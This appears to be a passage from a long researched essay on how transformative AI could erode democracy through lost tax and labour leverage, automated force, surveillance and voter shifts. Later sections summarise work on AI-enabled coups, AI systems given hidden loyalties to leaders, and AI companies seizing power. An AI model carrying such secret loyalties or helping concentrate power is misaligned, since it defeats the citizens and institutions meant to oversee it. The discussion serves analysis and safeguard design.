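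Three other assumptions matter more for democracy: the AI entity pays what it owes, its own welfare counts for nothing, and the government wants only to make people better off. The last one assumes away the political problem. A benevolent government should charge 4% or 11%, but Korinek and Lockwood do not ask why a government that no longer needed its citizens would be benevolent, or how it would collect from someone who owned the entire economy.

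### Whether a tax on spending gives citizens leverage

After large-scale automation, many people would pay consumption tax out of money the government had given them. If the state paid each citizen 100 and collected 20 of it back through a consumption tax, the public accounts would show 20 of revenue per citizen, but each citizen would cost the state a net 80.

Citizens would gain little leverage by threatening to withhold that 20. If they stopped buying things in protest, they would go hungry, and the government could retaliate by stopping the 100. Workers who strike today withhold something that the government and employers cannot easily get elsewhere, whereas people who live on transfers would be withholding the government's own money.

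Companies that sell food and clothes to ordinary people would want the payments to continue and might lobby for them. But owners as a group would be paying the taxes that fund their customers' purchases, so if the payments ended, they would save at least as much in tax as they lost in sales. A consumption tax can therefore solve the revenue shortage without making the government depend on its citizens again.

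### What oil has done to democracy

Oil states are the closest real test of what happens when governments stop needing taxpayers. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. After accounting for income, earlier level of democracy, Muslim population and OECD membership, he found that oil alone lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995. Exports of food and other crops, which employ many people and earn little rent, had no such effect.

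New oil damaged democracy most in poor countries. Ross considered a hypothetical country of 20 million people that begins to export $10 billion of oil a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points in five years if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. He saw no discernible effect in rich democracies such as Britain, Norway and the United States.

Oil countries may differ from others in ways these comparisons miss. When Ross controlled for anything particular to the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60%. When he also controlled for every fixed difference between countries, in effect comparing each country with its own past, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

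Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, focused on that kind of comparison, using data going back to 1800. They found no tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and some signs of the opposite. Of 53 resource-reliant countries, they judged that 8 fitted a resource curse, 19 fitted a resource blessing, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

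In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that the curse is real but recent. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the industry or forced better terms, and one study that Andersen and Ross cite estimates that the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If the curse works through government revenue, it should appear only after that change, and it does. From 1940 to 1980, countries with significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate as others. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with oil. Oil countries also became somewhat more democratic in those years, so comparing them with their own past makes oil look harmless.

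The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Andersen and Ross estimate that about $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point on a 100-point scale if the increase came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies, found a negative link between oil and democracy that was more than trivial but varied with region and institutions. Gaps in the data also make the estimates less certain, because authoritarian governments publish less and many studies drop the countries and years with missing figures.

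The timing supports the fiscal theory, since oil began to affect politics when the money reached governments. It also limits the comparison with AI, because today's AI companies keep their own profits, as Western oil companies did when no resource curse was visible. A closer parallel would require governments to take most of the profits through taxes or ownership.

More importantly for liberal democracies, Andersen and Ross note that other studies found oil income keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no effect, on average, on existing democracies. Oil is therefore good evidence that a government with its own income can resist demands for democracy, but much weaker evidence that an established democracy will decay once it has such an income.

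### Norway, Botswana and the role of earlier institutions

If strong institutions protect a country from the resource curse, the effect of oil money depends on how democratic the country was when the money arrived. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested this on 12 countries. They compared each one with a weighted mix of countries that had no oil shock and had been similar beforehand. In most cases oil reduced democracy in the long run, but it did not do so in countries that were already highly democratic.

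Norway, the best-known case, had been a stable democracy since its independence in 1905, with a capable civil service, sound courts and an inquisitive press, when it found oil in the 1960s. It has saved much of the income in a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion. But Norway has never been in the position that Drago and Laine describe, because most of the state's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and most working-age Norwegians have jobs and pay substantial taxes. Its institutions have managed the oil income well, but they have not had to survive the loss of ordinary tax revenue.

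Botswana is a harder test because it was very poor at independence in 1966, shortly before its diamond mines opened. By 1995, its exports of minerals other than fuel were worth 35% of GDP, the highest figure in a ranking by Ross. It had relatively inclusive institutions before the mines opened, and it has held regular multiparty elections ever since. Diamond money may have helped the same party win every election until 2024, when it lost during a slump in diamond sales and gave up power peacefully. Despite regular elections, the wealth has not spread widely, and Botswana remains one of the most unequal countries in the world.

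Economists often present these two countries as successes, as van der Ploeg (2011) does in *Natural Resources*, but successes alone cannot show how often good institutions fail. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and oil income helped him pay for popular programmes while he weakened the courts and the opposition. Guyana began pumping oil in 2019. Swenson and Schmoll find that its politics have not changed in the way the resource curse would predict, though it is too early to be sure. Institutions built before the money arrives seem to greatly improve a country's chances of staying democratic, but they do not guarantee it. With AI, this favours the rich democracies, as long as they have not already weakened by the time the money arrives.

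### Do people who pay tax demand more?

Comparisons between countries cannot show whether taxation itself makes people demand more of their government. A tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, provides stronger evidence. Weigel (2020) studied the campaign with the provincial government in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*. In 2016, the government randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods its tax collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for the property tax on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, and almost none did.

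The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the visited neighbourhoods also became about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government, even though taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income. The effect was still present about eight months after the visits.

People who paid were no more likely to take part than people who did not. Participation was associated with being on the tax register, and many speakers at the meetings wanted better services before they would pay. One complained that the government did nothing about erosion, "so why should we pay?" These demands are close to the bargain in the fiscal theory. Weigel also found signs of another mechanism, in which the campaign convinced people that the government was more capable than they had thought and therefore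 worth lobbying.

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) compared taxes with windfalls among 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that depends on natural resources and central government grants. One group paid a simulated tax and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes. The other paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. The taxed group was more willing to monitor the government and more likely to withdraw support from the incumbent, apparently because its members felt the budget belonged to them. There was little sign that they became more politically active in general. People in the windfall group were less inclined to seek information, but they were no more tolerant of waste when they learned of it.

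A team that reran Paler's code on her data reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked, according to a database run by FORRT, an open-science network, although the database lists the attempt as failed. The team checked her calculations, not whether people elsewhere would react the same way. The effect found in Congo may also be limited to its setting. ICTD, a research centre on taxation, points out that most people in Kananga were facing a property tax demand for the first time, and that the effect could fade as they get used to it.

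Neither experiment took a tax away from people who had paid it all their lives. Citizens of an old democracy might keep seeing the budget as theirs out of habit, at least for a generation. Alvarado et al. (2024) tested a related idea with a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees. They found it easier to change people's sense of ownership over taxes than over windfalls, but many people barely knew what taxes they paid, which weakened that sense. Relying on consumption taxes has the same drawback, because shoppers rarely notice a tax that is already in the price. Showing the tax separately on receipts might improve accountability a little, even where it gives citizens no leverage.

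### How governments might fill the gap

A fall in wage taxes need not cause an immediate crisis. Governments borrowed in recessions and during the Covid-19 pandemic, when revenue fell and spending rose. Even if jobs disappeared within months, governments might therefore have several years to find new taxes. But many rich countries already have large debts and ageing populations. Higher productivity would raise revenue only as far as it raised taxable income, and most countries tax labour more heavily than capital. Replacing civil servants with AI would not save enough either, since pay is only about 16% of government spending in high-income countries.

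The least disruptive response is to tax something else, such as consumption, land, inheritances, wealth or profits. Each has its difficulties. Wealth and profits can move abroad, for example, and inheritance taxes have rarely raised much. A government that had not prepared might turn to cruder methods:

- It could cap interest rates and stop savers from moving money abroad, so that they have to lend to the state cheaply. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China partly financed their industrialisation in this way.
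- It could print money and let inflation erode people's savings. Countries that use the euro cannot do this on their own, and it does not help with debts in a foreign currency.
- It could take assets without fair compensation. In 1992, Italy took 0.6% of all bank deposits overnight. In 1933, the United States made people sell it their gold at $20.67 an ounce, well below the likely market price.
- It could default on its debts, at the expense of whoever holds them, including pension funds.

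Methods of raising money such as inflation are quick because they do not require people's cooperation, but this also makes them bad for representation. A parliament debates a new tax and taxpayers can organise against it, whereas inflation reduces the value of savings without a vote, and savers cannot refuse. Taxes on profits and rents take years to design, so a government that starts late is more likely to end up using methods that give citizens no say.

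### Why poorer states face a different risk

Poor countries have less wage tax to lose, partly because many workers there have no employer to deduct it. According to Weigel, countries with weak states collect only about 10% of GDP in tax, less than a third of the OECD average. African governments raise roughly half of their tax revenue from goods and services, about a fifth from companies, and usually less than a fifth from personal income tax.

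For these countries, the greater danger is that AI will keep the bargain from forming, rather than break an existing one. Rich countries broadened their tax base as people moved into formal jobs. If AI stops such jobs from multiplying elsewhere, governments there may never need to register and tax most of their people, who would then miss the chance to ask for something in return. Some rulers may also gain new income from minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo already gets about a third of state revenue from mining, and demand for AI hardware could raise the price of its minerals. Ross's estimates suggest that such windfalls do the most political damage in countries as poor as the DRC.

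Profits may also leave the country. If a Kenyan bank replaces its clerks with an American AI service, Kenya loses the tax on their wages, while the AI company records its profit in the United States or a tax haven. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing AI use in the customer's country. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and the tax would add a percentage to that bill. Even a country with no AI industry could collect it. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens, and if it could not, the tax office would assume an average amount for that type of model.

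The proposal leaves out the AI use that poor countries most need to tax. Like Korinek and Lockwood, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, because taxing AI that businesses use in production would discourage investment. The Kenyan bank would therefore pay no tax on the service that replaced its clerks. Kenya could tax business use too, but that would make AI more expensive for its own firms. Companies could also avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own computers. And a small country would have to resist pressure from the United States, which threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in regional groups, which would be harder to intimidate.

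A tax on land and buildings has fewer of these problems. Land cannot move to a tax haven, and taxing its unimproved value does not reduce the supply. To collect the tax, officials also have to find out who lives where and ask them for money, which drew people into politics in Kananga. The campaign there raised property tax to just under 5% of the provincial government's revenue, which is useful but far from enough to run a state. Expanding the tax would mean charging the owners of the most valuable plots, who in an unequal society often have the most influence over the tax office.

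## Why rulers need workers, soldiers and officials, and how AI changes that

Governments need their people's work as well as their taxes. Workers keep the economy running, soldiers and police enforce the government's rule, and officials carry out its decisions. If enough of them stop at the same time, even an armed government can fall.

In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The unions called a general strike that shut down much of the capital, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up within five days. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building anyway and voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it. The Constitutional Court, which later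 removed Yoon from office, partly credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Refusing an order does not always prevent it from being carried out. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and the troops went in under someone else. It is harder for a ruler to replace thousands of people who refuse.

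AI would weaken these kinds of leverage in different ways and perhaps at different times. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so automation weakens them directly. Mass protests can work even if the protesters have no jobs, because a large crowd can overwhelm the police or make them reluctant to use force. Protests would lose that power if surveillance stopped crowds from forming or if machines replaced the police. A country could have mass unemployment while its police were still human, in which case its citizens could still exert pressure by protesting after strikes had stopped working.

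### When revolt is a credible threat

Acemoglu and Robinson set out a model of when an elite gives way in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). A rich elite rules a poor majority that could revolt and take everything. Let θ be the elite's share of national income, and μ the share of income that a revolt would destroy. Without a revolt, the poor receive 1 − θ. After one, they own whatever survives, which is 1 − μ. Revolt therefore pays, and is a credible threat, when

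θ > μ

The table applies this to a country with an income of 100.

| Elite's share (θ) | Share a revolt would destroy (μ) | Income of the poor without a revolt | Income of the poor after a revolt | Credible threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 20 | 10 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 5 | 10 | Yes |

When an elite fears unrest, giving everyone the vote is more convincing than promising the poor more money. The elite would have no reason to keep such a promise once the protests ended. Extending the vote hands over the power to set taxes, which is harder to take back.

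The elite's other option is repression. In the first row of the table, the poor will accept democracy only if it brings them at least 50, so the elite has to give up at least 30. If sending in the army would cost the elite 40, counting pay, damage and lost trade, the elite does better to concede, but if AI cuts that cost to 10, repression becomes the better option.

Greater inequality makes revolt more tempting, which forces the elite to respond, but cheaper repression makes the elite more likely to use force instead of making concessions. Inequality also means the elite has more to lose from democracy. If its share of the economy rose from 80% to 90% and a revolt would still destroy half the economy, it would have to give up at least 40% of the economy instead of 30% to prevent one. Acemoglu and Robinson expect countries to become democratic most often at middling levels of inequality, because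 few people demand change in very equal countries and the elite has too much to lose in very unequal ones.

AI could also increase or reduce how much a revolt destroys. Rebels who captured a data centre might find that its owners had locked the models or moved them abroad. But an automated factory might keep running without its old managers, which would make it worth more to the rebels than a factory whose engineers had fled.

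The simple model also assumes that a revolt always succeeds. If a failed revolt leaves the poor with nothing, revolting is worthwhile for them only if p × (1 − μ) is greater than 1 − θ, where p is the chance of success. In the first row, p must be above 40%. A government that could identify organisers early might push the chance below that without using violence.

In the model, the equivalent danger for an existing democracy is a coup. The rich support one when they would lose less from the damage it does than from the taxes voters impose. Transformative AI could affect both losses, because voters without wages would want higher taxes and a coup would need fewer soldiers. But the rich may not need a coup if they can keep taxes low by lobbying or moving their money abroad.

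### Evidence that elites concede out of fear

Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* explains why the theory is hard to test. The theory is about the threat of a revolution, which nobody can observe directly. Counting protests instead does not solve the problem, because something else, such as a recession, might cause both the protests and the reform.

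Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen avoided part of this problem by looking at revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which could frighten a government without being a product of its own politics. They found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after such events. The economist Roger Congleton objects that reforms generally went through under existing constitutional rules, and that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform. Both could be right, since fear of revolution can lead a parliament to pass reforms under the existing rules.

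Some political scientists reject the focus on the poor and argue that newly rich groups pushed for democracy because they wanted protection from the state. If they are right, the owners of AI companies might defend the courts and parliaments that protect their property, but they would have little reason to defend other people's right to vote.

### Whose protests bring democracy

For *Who Revolts?* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig collected data on the social make-up of opposition movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow when industrial workers or the urban middle classes dominated the opposition than when other groups did or when there was no organised mass opposition. The relationship was stronger in urban societies and in recent decades. When the researchers separated the two groups and accounted for other explanations, the result for industrial workers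 remained very robust, but the evidence on the middle classes was mixed.

The same researchers point out in *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019) that this does not fit the stereotype of the working class as a danger to democracy. Industrial workers have practical advantages as protesters because they work in large groups, often belong to unions and can stop production. Poland's Solidarity movement began with a shipyard strike in 1980, grew to about 10 million members and had negotiated partly free elections by 1989.

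AI may replace office workers before manual workers, so industrial workers, the group with the best record, could keep their leverage for longer. But they are already a small group in rich countries. Fewer than a tenth of American employees work in manufacturing, and democracy has survived the decline. The study examined movements that opposed a regime, often a dictatorship, so it provides much less evidence about whether a country that already has elections needs industrial workers to keep them.

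### Mass armies and the vote

Charles Tilly argued in 1990, as von Knebel does now, that rulers' need for soldiers helped ordinary people gain political rights. Some extensions of the vote fit this argument well. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or older who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

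Other countries raised mass armies without giving their soldiers much say in government. Prussia had conscription for most of the nineteenth century, but from 1849 its voting system gave the votes of the richest taxpayers far more weight than other votes. The Soviet Union had one of the largest armies in history and no competitive elections. A need for soldiers may strengthen people's demands, but it doesn't guarantee that rulers will meet them.

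Technology has already reduced rulers' need for soldiers once. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons such as missiles made them less useful in the late twentieth. The United States ended its draft in 1973, France stopped calling up conscripts in 2001 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. None of the three countries took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. This is good evidence against the idea that democracy lasts only as long as the mass army does.

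Professional soldiers can still refuse an order. The special forces that entered South Korea's parliament were mostly professionals, and many hesitated. Shrinking an army preserves this safeguard, but replacing most of the remaining soldiers with machines would remove it.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

China provides some of the best evidence on whether AI already makes repression easier. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with Chinese government procurement contracts. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the study used 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020, from a database that extracts events from news reports, and nearly 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019.

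Local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition AI, which reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also innovated more afterwards. An autocracy might therefore strengthen its AI industry by buying tools of repression, then use the industry's better products to repress more effectively. Each repetition of this cycle would lower what Acemoglu and Robinson call the cost of repression.

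The study relies on news reports, which miss many protests, especially in a country that censors them, though this would distort the results only if reporting changed along with the purchases. An official who buys cameras after a riot may also deal with the grievance behind it, so less unrest does not necessarily mean that people were afraid. Cameras also do not make protest impossible. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid-19 restrictions, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, although the virus was already spreading too fast to contain.

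Facial recognition still depends on police officers to make arrests, so the study is about AI that makes human police more effective. It also covers a country that was already a dictatorship. A democracy that bought the same cameras would still have courts and elections to restrain their use.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) generalize from these kinds of leverage in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people control large institutions both deliberately, by voting, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and as a side effect of being needed. For example, a government that wants a strong economy has to keep its workers healthy and educated, whatever it thinks of them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this side effect may matter more than the vote, but that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

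A government can't do too much harm to the groups from which it recruits its soldiers, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automating the police and armed forces would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance would make it harder for everyone else to revolt.

This could happen without a dictator planning it. A government might automate its army because its rivals are doing so, its tax office because software is cheaper, and its courts because cases take too long. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but ministers would rely on AI to write and explain laws, and few citizens could understand them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people may still be richer than before. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the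 means to meet their basic needs.

Attempts to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it protects them from the market but gains power over them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, assume AI will keep advancing throughout this process. AI needs power stations, chip factories, customers and political permission, and people who are losing their jobs can still vote to obstruct it. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 show that many are willing to do so.

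Kulveit and colleagues expect anyone who resists replacing people with AI to lose to those who don't. This argument is stronger for countries than for companies. A country that slows down may fall behind a rival, but a national government can put the same limits on all its companies at once, so none of them loses by obeying.

Their account is also better at explaining why a government could ignore its citizens than why it would want to. An elected politician who neglects voters still risks losing the next election, even if those voters pay no tax and don't serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues reply that removing people's rights would become easier, but someone would still need a reason to do it. A leader who fears prison after leaving office has one, and so do owners who face high taxes. In a country where nobody powerful wanted to take people's rights away, citizens' loss of leverage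 might do little harm for a long time.

### An army that a few people can run

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on his website. He thinks democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole. If ordinary people lost that economic leverage, the unwritten bargain behind democracy might stop working, and he worries this has already begun.

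Amodei's evidence is about wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of American GDP in the Gilded Age. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei was writing. These figures are evidence that wealth is extremely concentrated, but not that the economy has stopped needing workers. American companies could not operate for a week without their staff, so workers still have the leverage Amodei describes, even if they rarely use it.

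Amodei argues that today's dictators depend on people to carry out their orders, and that most people will accept only so much cruelty. An army of autonomous drones would have no such limits. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but he ranks democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and AI companies. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could use an army without anyone else's cooperation.

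The more people a coup needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to help. Suppose that each person has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that everyone goes along is less than 1% if the coup needs 100 people, but 86% if it needs three. Real people do not decide independently, since one refusal encourages others and leaders choose accomplices they trust. Even so, it is much easier to find three loyal people than 100.

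Amodei would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would allow autonomous weapons with strict safeguards, because democracies may need them against autocracies. This is the hardest part of his position to carry out, because a government could also use its defensive drones at home, and a leader could cite the foreign threat as a reason to remove the safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* adds that Anthropic has a defence contract worth up to $200 million and works with Palantir, whose software helps American immigration officers track down migrants. The Decoder accepts that this doesn't fundamentally contradict Amodei's limits, but warns that Anthropic's products could still strengthen autocracy at home.

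### How likely is rule by a few people?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that also appeared in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Heads of government play a part in most of that risk. The two most likely scenarios are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI and that a democracy's own leader joins forces with a top AI company.

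Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. nonplus explains that this figure is fairly low because the company's home government could notice the company's growing power and step in. A head of government already commands the forces that would step in. The main obstacle for such a leader is the people who would have to carry out the orders, and AI could replace them.

These figures are nonplus's personal judgement. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and their ranges are wide. They are also conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people in charge of them intend. Someone who gave each condition a 50% chance would put the risk from this scenario at about 6%. The argument about weakened democracies assumes that superintelligence does not arrive in the next 10 to 20 years,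 so the 23% figure applies to a different and more dangerous future.

Other writers disagree widely. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy above 50%, although that is a broader outcome than rule by fewer than 25 people. Cotra (2026) focuses more on companies in *Could a company overpower nations?*, and expects that every army will eventually depend on AI to defend itself against other armies' AI. The leading companies are now only months apart, but one of them could gain unprecedented power if AI began to improve itself very quickly. If armies depended on that company's models, its government might no longer be able to stop it. The 8% estimate from nonplus is low because it relies on governments having that ability.

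The ranking of the routes is more useful than the numbers. It suggests that laws aimed only at AI companies would not address most of the danger, and that a close partnership between a company and a president deserves particular attention.

### Legal limits on automated force

Most of the rules that restrain soldiers and police were written for human beings. In many democracies, soldiers must refuse an order that is clearly criminal, and a court can punish them if they obey. A drone cannot be punished, so the law would have to hold responsible whoever gave the order, set up the system or approved its use.

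Other laws restrict what the state may do, whoever does it. The United States has limited the use of its army for policing since 1878, though a president can get round this by invoking the Insurrection Act. The European Union restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, and its AI law does not cover military or national security uses. Some gaps appear only because AI removes old practical limits. As Amodei points out, the American constitution probably allows the government to record every conversation in a public street. Until recently this hardly mattered, because nobody could have listened to all the recordings.

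AI could also make rulers less dependent on officials. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein argues that AI removes the human limitations that held back earlier expansions of presidential power. A president cannot read every file or supervise every official, so officials have some freedom to follow the law as they understand it. An AI system could apply the president's wishes to every case.

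New laws could keep more people involved by requiring a person to approve each use of force, limiting how many machines one operator may control, or making large operations depend on the consent of a court or legislature as well as the executive. These rules would slow an army down, which could be fatal in a war against a faster enemy. The delay would matter far less at home, where the police rarely need to act against thousands of people within seconds. A country could therefore have strict rules for machines it uses on its own streets and looser ones for those that defend its borders.

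### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could also build refusal into the AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that an institution's leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, or that someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Their remedies include rules on legitimate uses of AI and technical measures to enforce them. An AI system might then refuse to help rig an election, much as Georgia's secretary of state refused in January 2021 when President Trump asked him to "find" enough votes to reverse the state's result.

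An AI system would often have difficulty telling whether an order was lawful. An instruction to find someone's address could be part of a murder investigation or of a plan to arrest the opposition. A human officer might hear rumours, read the news or ask a colleague, whereas an AI system might see only the request. Refusing too readily would obstruct ordinary policing, but a ruler could exploit an overly compliant system by dividing an illegal operation into tasks that each looked harmless.

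Someone also has to decide what the system refuses. Leaving this to the developer gives a private company a veto over an elected government, but if the government decides, the people the safeguard is meant to restrain can switch it off. One option is to have the legislature write the rules and require a court or independent inspector to approve any change. Davidson and colleagues similarly want several actors to have the power to prevent a coup.

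Even good rules would not fully replace human consciences, because copies of the same model tend to behave alike. In a human army, some soldiers obey, some refuse and many hesitate, so a ruler cannot be sure an order will be carried out. Ten thousand copies of one model might all refuse an illegal order, which would be better than any human army has managed. But if someone found a way to make one copy obey, the others would probably obey too. Using models from several developers would make it less likely that they all obey, but the army would have more systems to test and protect from hackers.

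## How job losses and AI persuasion could change what voters choose

People who can no longer strike or refuse an order may still be able to vote, but voting is only a partial safeguard because most recent democratic backsliding began with an election. Voters in Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela elected leaders who weakened the courts and the press, and then re-elected those leaders. AI could make such results more common if people who lose their jobs to AI turn to such leaders, or if AI systems persuade voters to support them.

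### What robots and Chinese imports did to voting

Industrial robots spread through western European factories from the 1990s. Their effect on voting is hard to measure because a person's current job may already be a result of automation. Someone who would once have welded car doors may now drive a delivery van, and so appear unaffected. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the pre-automation labour market. They measured each person's exposure by combining these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for nativism, worries about status, traditional values and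 globalization.

In an earlier paper, Anelli and his co-authors studied 14 countries between 1993 and 2016. They used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to rule out local causes, such as a national recession that changed both investment and votes. They found that people more exposed to robot adoption were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

Automation is only one cause of the radical right's rise, and job losses do not have to push voters to the right. Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that he and his colleagues suspect the decline of trade unions partly explains why they have done so. Colantone is more hopeful about automation than about imports. He told Bocconi University that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas companies that adopt robots tend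 to grow, and governments could tax that growth to help people who lose out.

Imports from China had a similar effect in the United States. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared areas whose industries faced more and less Chinese competition between 2000 and 2016. They found that more exposed counties moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections. In elections to Congress, moderate Democrats lost ground. Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. The researchers call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

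In a separate note on the 2016 election, the same economists estimated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton and made her president. Donald Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a modest effect would have been enough to change the result.

Research of this kind compares people or places hit harder by a shock with those hit less, so it can't show what would happen if AI threatened nearly everyone's job at once. A shock that broad might create a majority in favour of sharing the gains, instead of a resentful minority that feels left behind.

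### How much voters forgive their own side

A leader who wants to weaken democracy also needs supporters to put up with it. Graham and Svolik (*Democracy in America?*, 2020) tested whether Americans would by asking a nationally representative sample to choose between pairs of invented candidates with different parties and policies. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings or prosecuting critical journalists. Only about 3.5% of voters would have abandoned their preferred candidate over such a position, so a candidate heading for 52% of the vote would still get just over 50%, even if all the deserters switched to the opponent.

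Graham and Svolik found a similar result in a real election. Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate in Montana's 2017 special election for the House of Representatives, assaulted a reporter the day before the election. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast after the news broke. Few of Gianforte's supporters deserted him, and he won by about six points.

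Voters can behave this way without disliking democracy. In *Polarization versus Democracy*, Svolik points out that Venezuelans had long been among the strongest supporters of democracy in Latin America. In Hungary and Turkey, the opposition and the press warned voters about their leaders for years. Svolik argues that voters care about democracy but also about taxes, religion or immigration, so the further apart the parties are on these issues, the more voters give up by punishing their own party for undermining democracy.

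This makes the loss of moderates in areas exposed to Chinese imports more worrying than the shift to the right. If AI pushes the parties apart in the same way, each will be able to get away with more misconduct. Mass unemployment could also raise the stakes of elections directly. A voter whose whole income is a government payment may forgive a great deal in the party that promises to keep paying it.

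### Would office workers react like factory workers?

Some of the clearest evidence that people are losing jobs to AI concerns young office workers. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25. They estimated that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. The American labour share of income fell to a record low in 2026, but it does not show how many jobs have been lost to AI since that study.

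Evidence of a political reaction is harder to find. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who thought AI was likely to replace them were no more likely than others to say they would vote for a right-wing or populist party. They were also less pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, perhaps because many of them expected AI to create work in their industry.

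Workers who expected AI to harm their whole industry were more negative. In Britain, they were more likely to think the political and economic system was "rigged", and some groups of them wanted more redistribution. But a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether fear of AI made people distrust the system or distrustful people were more afraid of AI. Most respondents also still had their jobs, whereas the studies of robots and imports covered years in which many factory jobs had already gone.

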